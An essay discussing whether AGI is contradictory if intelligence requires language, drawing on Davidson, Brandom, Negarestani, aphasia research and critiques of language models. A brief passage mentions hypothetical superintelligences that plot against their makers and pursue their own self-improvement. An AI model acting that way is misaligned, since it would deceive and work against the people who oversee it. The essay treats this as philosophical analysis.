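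A bigger problem is that the thought experiment describes one route from sensation to judgement, but the constitutive claim is true only if language is part of every route. The same review contrasts the book with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its model of the world when a prediction fails. An automaton built this way could discover, without being told, that the monkey still exists behind the monolith, because the monkey keeps coming out on the other side. Davidson could reply that correcting a prediction is different from understanding that it was false, since even a thermostat corrects itself. But a thermostat has no model of hidden objects, and it is hard to say exactly what the predicting automaton lacks, apart from the ability to talk about its mistake.

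Kanzi's upbringing may also matter less than its abilities. An engineer could copy the finished Kanzi's memory into a new machine that had never met a speaker, and the copy would seem to judge as well as the original. In 1987 Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of him. He denied that this "Swampman" would have any thoughts, because none of its words had a history of use. The copied Kanzi is an easier case because its words do have a history, although it is the original Kanzi's. If the copy can judge, an intelligence need not have grown up in a community, even if it must have a language.

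### Why Negarestani rejects superintelligence but accepts AGI

Negarestani objects that advocates of unbounded superintelligence never explain what would make it intelligent. They regard the mind as a device for processing information, and a greater mind as one that processes more, a picture he calls flat. He argues that if a mind needs no particular organisation, we could attribute one to a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese. He says the "myth of a superintelligence" comes from leaving out the conditions a thing must meet to count as intelligent.

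He adds that people who tell the usual stories about superintelligence reintroduce those conditions without saying so. The machine in such a story has aims of its own, revises them, improves itself and plots against its makers. To plot, it must know what it wants, work out what other people believe and decide what to tell them. Kanzi gained these abilities by joining a community. This is a good objection to anyone who describes a mind wholly unlike ours and then attributes familiar schemes to it, but it doesn't count against the more modest prediction that a machine might outdo people at nearly everything while reasoning in much the same way.

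Le also reports an argument against modelling general intelligence on induction, which means inferring what will happen from what has happened. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not guarantee future ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem worse with the invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds not examined before that date. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. If he was right, learning from experience depends on the history of a language.

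But Hume's problem affects people as much as machines, and nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. Goodman's problem shows that a learner needs some preference among hypotheses before it sees the evidence, and evolution or an engineer could supply one without any conversation. Negarestani's positive suggestion, that general intelligence combines induction with other methods of inquiry, is easier to accept.

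Negarestani is not a sceptic about AGI. He defines mind by what it does, so a machine that did the same things would have one. *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* argues that an AGI should mirror the abilities that make human thought possible but not the accidents of human beings, such as our bodies, our nervous systems, and even the grammar of our languages. He thinks that sceptics who tie intelligence to human biology and enthusiasts who expect it to emerge from enough simple problem-solving both start from too narrow a picture of what is human.

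His main example concerns time. Most of us assume that time flows from past to future, and verb tenses build this assumption into nearly everything we say in languages such as English. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suspected that this direction was an illusion caused by our restricted viewpoint. He suggested that the universe as a whole has no direction of time, just as space has no up or down. Creatures in each region would call the direction in which disorder increases around them "the future", just as people on opposite sides of the Earth point in opposite directions for "down". If Boltzmann was right, tensed language may be poorly suited to physics, and Negarestani asks whether we should switch to formal languages with more neutral ways of relating events. An AGI might think in such a language from the start, and might experience time differently from us.

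On this argument, a superintelligence would surpass present human thought by using a better language. In a conversation with his editor, Mackay, at the book's launch in 2018, Negarestani credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the idea that we see the limits of a language by describing it in a more expansive one, rather than by stepping outside language altogether. Mackay says the book anticipates artificial languages that could surpass natural ones in both grammar and meaning.

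Negarestani also concludes that nobody needs to fear a malevolent AGI, because a machine that really used concepts could revise its goals in discussion with others. This doesn't seem to follow, since being able to respond to reasons doesn't guarantee doing so, and many cruel people have been fluent speakers and good reasoners.

### Language as the medium of understanding

Another case for the constitutive claim comes from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Hans-Georg Gadamer held that language is the medium in which we understand anything, not a tool we apply afterward. In his view, nobody can inspect the world without language, because language has already shaped what there is to notice.

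Debts, for example, exist among people who can promise, remind and forgive. Nobody first observes debts and then invents a word for them, and someone who didn't understand those practices could watch a borrower and a lender all day without seeing a debt. The same is true of marriages, insults and scientific theories. The view is much less convincing for trees and cats, because a creature can deal with them without any words.

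Oxford University Press's *Artificial Intelligence?* argues that no machine can be intelligent. It describes human intelligence as an intuitive grasp of meaningful relations, which relies on both language and bodily experience, and it endorses the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus's summary, "knowing one's way around in the world". It concludes that attributing understanding to algorithms is a category mistake because they have neither a body nor a world, and that no amount of computing power would change that.

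A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM applies a similar view to large language models. It argues that someone who makes a promise risks losing other people's trust if the promise isn't kept. A language model can produce the words "I promise", but it has no concerns of its own and no relationship to lose, and when it causes harm we hold its designers responsible. The column therefore distinguishes between predicting the words of a commitment and making one.

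Brandom would recognise the distinction, but it is unclear how much of it is permanent. Whether someone is responsible for a promise depends partly on how others treat them. A small child's promises count for little at first and gradually for more. The column's contrast would be harder to draw if people came to hold some future machine to its promises, and the machine kept track of them and made amends when it broke them. Negarestani accepts this possibility. He regards being human, in the sense that matters, as an entitlement that anything able to take part in judgement could acquire.

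The hermeneutic version is also in tension with the claim it is supposed to support. The column quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We know more than we can tell", and argues that reading a description of a skill doesn't teach anyone to perform it. A good surgeon knows how to do many things that she could never put into a textbook. If such knowledge is part of intelligence, then intelligence is partly made of something other than language. The column may have identified a serious obstacle to machine intelligence in machines' lack of bodies and concerns, but that lack doesn't make the idea of a machine that transcends language any more contradictory.

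### Whether an automatic process can replace the speakers

In Le's reconstruction, Nick Land rejects the claim that general intelligence is made of language. How much Land's Bitcoin example supports his position depends on how Bitcoin works.

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the official record. In Bitcoin, many computers each keep a copy of a shared record called the blockchain. Computers compete to add the next batch of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation but whose solution is easy to check. The others reject any batch that spends a coin twice, and they build on the chain that took the most calculation to produce. To alter an old payment, someone would have to redo the puzzles from that point on and overtake everyone else. Users don't have to trust each other, and a good argument that a rejected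 payment was valid would not get it accepted.

Land thinks this can replace debate and improve on it, because human judgement is open to error and bias. But Bitcoin's rules largely determine who owns a coin, much as the rules of chess determine what checkmate is, rather than discovering an independent fact. People have also had to overrule the software. In August 2010 someone exploited a programming error to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the system is supposed to have no more than 21 million. The software accepted the transaction as valid, and only people who could say what the rule was for were in a position to call it wrong. Developers and users decided that it was a mistake, released a corrected program and persuaded others to abandon that version of the record.

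Negarestani answers both Land and Le by name in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately rude talk. His main argument is that surviving a process of selection doesn't show that something deserved to survive, or even what the process was selecting for.

Machine learning illustrates this better than Bitcoin does. Researchers found that a neural network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a spot malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the spots that worry them. Training had selected a network that scored well but relied partly on rulers. Further automatic tests on photographs without rulers would weed out such a network, as a Landian could reply, but somebody first has to see that the network shouldn't rely on rulers.

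Land also argues that intelligence needs no speakers to set its goals. In his view, a system needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, so every intelligent system really wants more intelligence. Negarestani replies that a writer needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that the writer really wants oxygen and not writing. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a system that does pursue its own improvement could succeed without discussing anything.

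Land's best point is more general, and Negarestani does not fully answer it. Le mentions connectionism, the approach behind neural networks, which does not use explicit symbolic rules. Such a system could be reliably right about some subject without being able to justify any of its answers. If reliability is enough for intelligence, then intelligence does not require speakers. Negarestani insists that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence", but this is a version of the recognition claim and needs a separate defence. Davidson's work on conceptual schemes supports the recognition claim, while Roden's work on posthumans challenges it.

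### Whether problem-solving is enough

Most AI researchers would reply more simply that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, and that using language is one way of doing this. Moynihan notes that Nick Bostrom defines intelligence as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to get what one wants. On this definition, a machine that designed better vaccines than any laboratory would be highly intelligent at that task even if it never made a claim.

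This is often called the functionalist reply, because functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. The label is a little misleading here, since Negarestani is a functionalist too. He and Bostrom disagree about which function matters. In the conversation with Mackay, Negarestani describes a hierarchy with problem-solving at the bottom and mind, which makes the world intelligible, above it. Above mind he puts intelligence, which decides what to think and how to use the mind's abilities. The vaccine designer solves its problem, but it can't consider whether this was the right problem, or whether the disease it was told to prevent is really two diseases.

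The functionalist can treat these as further problems to solve. A system that noticed the two diseases would design better vaccines, so a sufficiently good problem-solver would notice them. It might have to represent them with something like concepts, and those concepts might have to exclude one another as "red" excludes "green", but it would not have to defend the concepts to anyone. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it is enough for a system to correct itself privately, or whether a reason must be something one could offer to somebody else.

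Some of the disagreement is only about the word "intelligence". It can mean competence, the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation, or concept use, the ability to make judgements and defend them. Brandom and Negarestani have a strong case that concept use involves language or something very like it. Bostrom and others predict a machine with superhuman competence. Stated this way, the two positions do not contradict each other. To establish a contradiction, a critic must show that great competence across all domains is impossible without concept use.

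The critic may say that the other side changed the subject first. *Artificial Intelligence?* makes this accusation when it says that computer scientists, following Alan Turing, reduced intelligence to mathematical problem-solving. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either side. People call crows and chess programs intelligent without expecting them to defend a claim, but they also deny that someone who merely recites right answers understands those answers.

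Negarestani openly refines the concept, following Carnap's method of explication, in which a philosopher replaces a vague everyday concept with a more precise and useful one. This is a sensible way to treat a word as unclear as "intelligence", but it makes "general intelligence requires language" partly a proposal about how to use the term. If the proposal leads to a contradiction, people who use the term differently can reject the proposal and keep their own consistent concept of AGI.

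A critic can avoid this result by arguing, fairly, that concept use is already part of what everyone means by AGI. An AGI is supposed to do science, practise law and manage people, all of which involve making and defending claims. But then an AGI uses language by definition, so it hasn't transcended language in the sense of doing without it.

### How much better a reasoner could be

If the constitutive claim is true, it sets a minimum for general intelligence but no maximum. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) describes making a commitment as taking on the other commitments that follow from it, and people are not very good at working these out. Someone with 300 separate beliefs, each of which might be true or false, faces $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People use shortcuts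 instead of checking every combination, but they still miss contradictions for years. A machine that found most of these contradictions in minutes would be far better than any human at the activity Brandom describes.

It could also reason more widely. A contradiction between claims in two fields of medicine may go unnoticed for decades because nobody reads both literatures. Such a machine could compare the claims and ask researchers in both fields for their evidence.

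Gadamer's view also sets no limit on how many languages a mind could learn, or how far it could extend them. He thought that a language can always take in more, and that learning a foreign language widens a person's view of the world instead of replacing one closed view with another.

Actual systems may not develop along Kanzi's path at all. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit* observes that the book, published in 2018, covers little of deep learning. An essay excerpted on Triple Ampersand's site still accepts the book's account as a criterion for general artificial agency, but no longer as the likely course of AI. It argues that present systems can get steadily better at acting on their own without ever becoming reasoners that justify and revise their commitments. If that is right, a machine might exceed people at most of what they do and still fail the constitutive test, and its makers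 would have to decide whether the fault was in the machine or in the test.

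## Evidence on thinking without language

If using language is part of what general intelligence is, a person who loses language should lose general intelligence too. Researchers can test this because strokes and other injuries sometimes destroy most of a person's language but spare much of the rest of the brain. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review in *Nature*, considers such cases alongside brain scans and studies of deaf people and animals. It concludes that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

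They also separated claims that people often confuse. Language might be necessary for thought or merely helpful. People might also need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards, just as a mason needs a wooden frame to build a stone arch that then stands without it. The constitutive claim requires language to be part of thought itself.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, ranging from trouble finding words to being hardly able to produce or understand a sentence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe agrammatic aphasia, which mainly affects grammar. The men often couldn't work out who had done what to whom in a simple sentence, but they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets inside brackets. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits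 Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) rightly limits the conclusion to "the mature cognitive system", since all three had learned arithmetic before they lost language.

Logic is a harder test than arithmetic, which has its own notation and well-drilled procedures. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

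In one task, S.A. and G.S. saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to find the rule. If 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 becomes 8, 6, 8, the rule might be to copy the last number to the front. They could test each guess on a new list until they found the right one. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy volunteers. In a second task, they chose the shape that completed a pattern. They got 25 and 26 right out of 30, better than about 95% of people their age.

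Two people is a small sample, but profound aphasia is rare, and a patient with milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language remained. One real exception is also enough to refute the claim that language is necessary. A defender of that claim could suggest that S.A. and G.S. still thought in isolated words, but it is hard to see how words without grammar could express a rule about the order of a list.

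The evidence on causal reasoning is less consistent. Fedorenko and colleagues cite patients with severe aphasia who can reason about causes. But *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) mentions an earlier study in which one of two people with aphasia did poorly at arranging pictures into a story.

### What a quiet language network means

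Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. To find a volunteer's language network, researchers compare brain activity while the volunteer reads sentences with activity while they read made-up words. They then measure activity in the same areas during other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, but hardly at all to mathematics, computer code or working out what somebody else believes, tasks that other parts of the brain handle.

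Kean and colleagues did the same for logic. Reading sentences raised activity in the language network by 1.55 units more than reading made-up words did. Working out a rule raised it by only 0.26 units more than applying a known rule. Activity did not differ significantly between hard and easy visual patterns, or between hard and easy syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large."

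The syllogism result doesn't rule out that the language network contributes to reasoning. The network was very active during both easy and hard syllogisms, since volunteers had to read them. Subtracting the activity during easy syllogisms from the activity during hard ones shows that the extra difficulty doesn't make the network more active, but it would also remove any activity from reasoning that both kinds require. The patients couldn't read the syllogisms, so their results can't settle the question, though they did solve the visual patterns, which also involve some deduction.

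*Seeing inferences* studies deduction without reading. Volunteers watched scenes from which they could infer something by elimination, and the brain network active during the inference closely resembled the one for verbal reasoning. The paper attributes this to both drawing on logical forms that are not sentences. That explanation fits the data, but so does the view that people silently put the scene into words. Overlapping brain activity can't show which kind of reasoning depends on the other.

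Some neuroscientists also think this research relies too heavily on fMRI, a criticism cited in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Kean and colleagues themselves acknowledge that fMRI might miss a brief use of language, which electrodes inside the brain could detect.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) raise a more basic objection in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, a reply to the Nature paper. They argue that brain areas may become specialised as people gain expertise, so separate areas in adults don't show that the abilities developed separately. They also point out that although vision is plainly not linguistic, hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them. This is a good objection to the idea that language has no influence on thought, but it doesn't show that thought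 requires language, just as it doesn't show that sight does.

### Stroke patients who reason badly

Most people with aphasia score lower than S.A. and G.S. Baldo and colleagues studied 60 people who had each had a single stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. On the test of arranging pictures into a story, those with aphasia earned 35% of the points and those without it earned 61%. The researchers also gave 81 patients, some of them from the same group, a card-sorting task in which the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and changes the rule without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six possible sorts, compared with 4.4 for the rest, and patients with poorer speech comprehension tended to do worse on the task.

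Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, and that a stroke often damages both. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage, which was on average over four times as large in the 37 patients with aphasia as in the other 23, but adjusting for size doesn't account for location. Only five of the 37 scored in the significantly impaired range on the story test, while seven did on a test of spotting what is missing from a picture, which was supposed to need less reasoning. These averages are some evidence that language helps reasoning, but language isn't necessary for it if some people reason well without language.

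### Exact numbers and inner speech

The best evidence that language adds something to thought concerns numbers. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no word for any exact number, not even "one". In a 2008 study by Michael Frank and colleagues, an experimenter laid out a row of objects and asked Pirahã speakers to lay out the same number of something else. They did this almost perfectly while they could see the row. When the experimenter hid it, or dropped the objects one at a time into a can, they made more mistakes, and the mistakes resembled those people make when estimating.

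The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have number words up to about five. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that Munduruku speakers could compare large clouds of dots roughly as well as French speakers, but did badly at exact subtraction with numbers they had no words for.

Fedorenko and Gibson co-wrote both the Pirahã study and the later Nature paper. The Pirahã study described number words as a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities. The two papers are compatible if the technology need not be verbal. For example, a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bag for each sheep can check the flock exactly without knowing any number words. The Nature paper makes a similar point about the numeral "9", which is a symbol but need not belong to a spoken language.

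Healthy speakers also seem to use words for this purpose. In a standard experiment, people repeat nonsense syllables aloud while solving a problem, which makes it hard to talk to themselves. Baldo and colleagues report that this disrupts reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm does. Kean and colleagues object that many such experiments don't ensure the two distractions are equally difficult, and that repeating syllables occupies the brain areas for speech sounds rather than those for words and grammar.

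An experiment published in 2012 by Frank, Fedorenko and others answers the objection about difficulty, at least for numbers. English speakers matched quantities while doing a verbal task, and on some tests they began to estimate, much as the Pirahã had. A non-verbal task of matched difficulty did not have this effect. This suggests that people use number words while they think, and not only when they first learn to count. When the verbal task kept them from using number words, the speakers lost precision but could still estimate quantities.

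### Growing up without a language

Adults who lose language may still be relying on what it taught them. Deaf people whose families don't sign can grow up with hardly any language, so studying them is a better way to test whether people need language to acquire an ability. Some invent gestures, known as homesign, to communicate at home.

In a study published in 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues examined adult homesigners in Nicaragua who held jobs, used money and lived among people who count. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but for more than three things the number of fingers was often slightly wrong. Lupyan and colleagues take this as evidence that living in a society that counts isn't enough, and that people need to learn the number words.

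Another study from Nicaragua bears directly on Davidson's argument that only creatures that interpret speech can grasp the possibility of error. Deaf children there began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thinking or believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether some of these signers, as adults, understood that a person can have a false belief. The signers did worse than younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their scores had improved.

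Davidson would expect this. Yet Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that people with aphasia show no pronounced deficits in understanding other minds. They suggest that people need language to develop this understanding in the first place, since we learn what others think mainly by being told. If so, conversation teaches people about false beliefs, and they can still apply what they learned after they lose the ability to converse.

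Baldo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no language or schooling until she received hearing aids at 32. Before then, she had done household chores and looked after younger siblings. Afterwards, she learned many words but very little grammar. On a test with visual patterns, she solved every item that only required continuing a pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how the parts were related. She was also consistently poor at arranging pictures into a story, although she did well at jigsaws and at copying designs with blocks.

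Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores. That isn't certain, because schools teach children to read a row of pictures as a story, but children can learn to do jigsaws without school. Fedorenko and colleagues add that a child without language misses much information about the world, so we should expect some harm whether or not people think in words. They cite other deaf people who had little exposure to language and still learned mathematics and relational reasoning, sometimes with delays.

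*Brain function in language and associated networks in non- or minimally verbal children* proposes that autistic children who never learn to speak are the closest example of a human mind without language. It reports that their understanding of meaning never reaches normal levels, even on non-verbal tests designed for them, although some have a non-verbal IQ in the normal range. But autism affects much more than speech, so these findings don't isolate the effect of lacking language.

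### Chimpanzees that match relations

Many animals solve practical problems without ever having had a language, but the most relevant experiments test whether an animal can reason about an abstract relation. Suppose a chimpanzee sees two identical cups and must choose between a pair of identical shoes and a pair consisting of a lock and a ball. None of these objects looks like a cup, so to choose the shoes, the chimpanzee has to notice that the cups and the shoes share the relation of sameness.

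For a while, only chimpanzees with language training seemed able to do this. In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues tested three that had no such training but had learned to associate plastic tokens with "same" and "different". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that they did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee famous for her language training.

So a chimpanzee can compare relations without grammar or conversation. But the tokens seem to have mattered, and a token that stands for sameness serves one of the functions of a word. The findings about number are similar, since a few symbols make a large difference there too.

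### What the philosopher can answer

A follower of Davidson or Brandom can point out that S.A. and G.S. used language for decades before they lost it, and perhaps gained concepts from it that survived the loss. The studies of Nicaraguan signers make this plausible, but it is a claim about where concepts come from, while the constitutive claim is about what general intelligence consists of. If people can still reason after losing language, then language is not part of that ability, even if they needed it to develop the ability. The evidence that children need language also comes from observing people, so it might not apply to a machine, and it can't show that the definition of AGI contradicts itself.

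A better answer is that solving a problem is not the same as giving a reason. Brandom wouldn't credit a parrot with the concept of red for squawking at red things, and he could treat choosing the right shape as a more sophisticated response of the same kind. This is a fair reply to the pattern tests and the chimpanzee experiment, because both score only the choice. It is weaker against the number-list task, in which the patients had to form a guess, test it and drop it if it failed. G.S. also drew diagrams of rules he had discovered, including "reverse the numbers". Another person could compare such a diagram with the lists and tell him if he was wrong, which is much of what Brandom requires of a claim.

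The philosopher could say that a diagram like this belongs to a language in the broad sense of any public system of concepts, so G.S. lost English but not language. This is a reasonable defense of the constitutive claim, but a machine that reasons only in diagrams and equations then satisfies the claim too, and the argument no longer shows that AGI is contradictory.

The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that a person must use a natural language to reason. It is weak evidence against the broader idea that reasoning requires public symbols of some kind, because none of these studies tested someone who had no such symbols, and even Chelsea pointed and mimed.

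Another reply to the Nature paper, Watumull's *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, disagrees with it about what language does, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself, instead of expressing thoughts that already exist. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. Even if he is right about some thoughts, he would still have to explain how S.A. and G.S. had the thoughts they needed to find the rules.

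### Riley's argument against language models

Benjamin Riley's *Large Language Mistake*, published in The Verge in November 2025, uses the Nature paper to argue that there is little reason to expect larger language models to become as intelligent as people, because human thinking is largely independent of language and these models are fundamentally models of language. He points out that babies experiment with the world before they can talk. He also writes that nothing would remain of a language model without language, while a person without it can still think and fall in love.

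The first step is well supported, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post in reply, observes that separate brain areas for language and reasoning don't prevent language from carrying information about reasoning. For example, a network that learned to predict the next move in records of strong players' chess games would have to learn a good deal about chess, even though the records contain only notation. A person's language areas can leave reasoning to other parts of the brain, but a network that predicts text has no other parts, so it must develop whatever reasoning the predictions require.

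Riley could find better support in the Nature paper's discussion of the opposite problem. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language, so fluent language is not a reliable sign of good reasoning, in people or in chatbots. But this doesn't show how well a particular model reasons. The model's record is much better evidence of that than any brain scan.

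Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same machines. He argues that the only AI systems that reason broadly are those trained extensively on language. He thinks this is because language leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* about 3. A machine can work out what is likely to follow in text because it has so much less to keep track of. Rothschild leaves open how far this applies to people. His explanation suggests that another equally compact code might work as well, which would make language very useful for thought but not essential.

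Whether or not Riley is right about language models, a critic can't combine his argument with the argument that AGI is a contradiction. Riley's argument relies on people such as S.A. being intelligent without language, while the contradiction argument assumes that intelligence requires language by definition. If S.A. is intelligent, that assumption is false, so a critic who keeps it has to give up Riley's best evidence.

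A critic can keep both arguments by calling language necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, but must then give up the aphasia cases and argue only from people who speak well and reason badly. The critic might instead say that people need language only to acquire intelligence, but then training a machine on language looks like a sensible way to start, which Riley denies. Using the broad sense of "language" in one argument and the narrow sense in the other doesn't help much either, because developers also train these models on mathematics and computer code.

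Riley's own position suggests that AGI is a coherent idea. If human thought is largely independent of language, a machine that thought without language would be no more contradictory than a person who does. Riley mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world and plan actions in it, though Riley doesn't promise that this will work.

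## Whether an intelligence beyond human concepts could be recognised

A critic who gives up the claim that intelligence is made of language can still make the recognition claim that nothing could count as intelligent if we could never interpret it in our own language. The patients with aphasia, S.A. and G.S., don't refute this claim. The researchers could tell that they were reasoning because they solved puzzles the researchers understood. If a superintelligence's thoughts lay entirely beyond human concepts, we would have nothing to compare its answers with.

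### Davidson's case against untranslatable languages

Many writers have suggested that different cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution in their field, organise the world with different "conceptual schemes", and that nobody can translate between the most distant ones. Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this idea makes no good sense. One of his examples was the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that Hopi metaphysics was too alien for anyone to "calibrate" the language with English. Davidson observed that Whorf nonetheless used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

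Davidson treated a scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. An alien scheme would then be a language that we couldn't translate at all, and the difficulty is to say what would make it a language. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. If we can't translate it, we need some other sign that it is a language. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits the evidence.
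2. Nobody can organise a thing that has no parts. We can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. If the aliens' language sorts the same sort of things as ours, it must be very like ours.
3. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply true. So an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
4. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
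5. So we have no test that an untranslatable language could pass.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about truth, which Davidson based on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to give a statement for each sentence, such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of the statement translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. We couldn't write any such statement for a language that nobody could translate, and Davidson doubted that we would know what we meant by calling its sentences true.

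We might recognise a language we can't translate through an intermediary. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and that if a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. This reply seems too quick, because people who had traded with Saturnians for centuries without serious misunderstandings would have good reason to believe them about Plutonian, just as people who know no mathematics believe a mathematician who says that a page of symbols is a proof. Similarly, an AI system that we understood could give us evidence that one we didn't understand was intelligent.

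Davidson also considered languages that we can translate in part. Suppose you see a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, and a friend says "Look at that handsome yawl". Your friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, which has its smaller mast in a different place, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend can see the boat clearly, it's more likely that they use the word differently. You reach this conclusion by assuming that your friend is right about most things. Davidson thought that interpretation can't begin without this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. When a stranger says something odd, no general rule settles whether they have different beliefs or different concepts. So we could never be in a position to judge that somebody's concepts were radically different from ours.

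If Davidson is right, nobody could have grounds for saying that a machine thought in a language that had nothing in common with ours. But he also warned against concluding that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme. He reasoned that if we can't intelligibly say that schemes differ, we can't intelligibly say that they are the same either. He accepted that translation can break down locally, so long as it mostly succeeds. A superintelligence might talk to us about boats, debts and the weather, and agree with us about nearly all of it, but do physics we couldn't follow. We would recognise it as an intelligence because we could translate what it said about those other subjects.

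Davidson had little to say about an intelligence beyond human concepts, because he chose to neglect "possible asymmetries" in translation. A physicist's language can express anything a young child's can, but the child's can't express much of what the physicist's can. People who predict a superintelligence expect the same asymmetry between it and us.

We can also have reason to call something a language before we can translate it. Archaeologists recognised Linear B, a script on clay tablets from ancient Greece and Crete, as writing about fifty years before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. They could see repeated signs, numerals and lists. But they also knew that people had made the tablets, so the case doesn't prove that we would recognise the writing of a wholly alien mind.

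### Whether an answer that nobody can explain is noise

Some recent critics of superintelligence similarly argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, given enough time. If a mathematician produced a proof that no other mathematician could ever follow, these critics would call it a failure to communicate rather than a superior proof. They would likewise consider a machine's answer noise rather than a sign of higher intelligence if nobody could ever explain it to people, however much time and background they had. On this view, future machines may have much better equipment than people, such as more speed and memory, but they will not have a kind of understanding that is closed to us.

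The claim about experts is based on experience with human experts and human learners. Nobody has managed to explain prime numbers to a dog, for example, so the claim may be true of every human pair and still be no evidence about other minds.

People can also test whether an answer is noise. Suppose a machine predicts whether each of forty new drugs will work, and a random guess about each has a 50% chance of being right. The probability that forty random guesses would all be right is $1/2^{40}$, about one in a trillion. If the machine got all forty right, its answers would not be noise, even if nobody could follow its explanation. People can often check an answer without knowing where it came from. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers to confirm that they give a certain 600-digit number, without learning how somebody found the primes.

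The critic can answer that success isn't the same as intelligence, since natural selection produced the eye without understanding optics. That is fair, and it means unexplained success is evidence only of competence. But the critic is then no longer arguing that the answers are noise, and is returning to the earlier dispute about whether intelligence is competence or concept use.

Even on the stricter view, it is unclear why humans must be able to follow the reasons. Two machines might challenge each other's claims, withdraw the ones they couldn't defend, and hold each other to the rest. They would then be doing everything Brandom requires of concept users, and it would be strange to deny that they were reasoning merely because no human could join in.

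### From what we could recognise to what could exist

The claim that "nothing could count as intelligent if we could never interpret it" is ambiguous. It may mean that we would never have reason to call such a thing intelligent, or that it would not be intelligent. Davidson's argument supports only the first reading, but a critic who calls superintelligence incoherent needs the second.

To see what is missing, let $Ix$ mean that $x$ is an intelligence, $Rx$ that people recognise $x$ as one, and $\Diamond$ that something is possible. At best, Davidson establishes $\neg\Diamond Rx$ for a mind that nobody could interpret. To reach $\neg Ix$, the critic also needs the premise

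$$Ix \rightarrow \Diamond Rx$$

which means that people could recognise any intelligence there is.

One might defend this premise with the principle that people could know any truth. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that is a serious objection to this principle. Suppose that Julius Caesar had exactly 91,212 hairs on his head when he died, and that nobody ever finds this out. Then it is true that Caesar had 91,212 hairs and nobody ever knows it. But nobody could know this truth, because anyone who did would know that Caesar had 91,212 hairs, and then it would be false that nobody ever knows it. So unless people eventually know every truth, there are some truths that they can't know. The critic could restrict the principle to minds, but would then have to explain why minds, unlike other things, can't exist unless we are able to recognise them.

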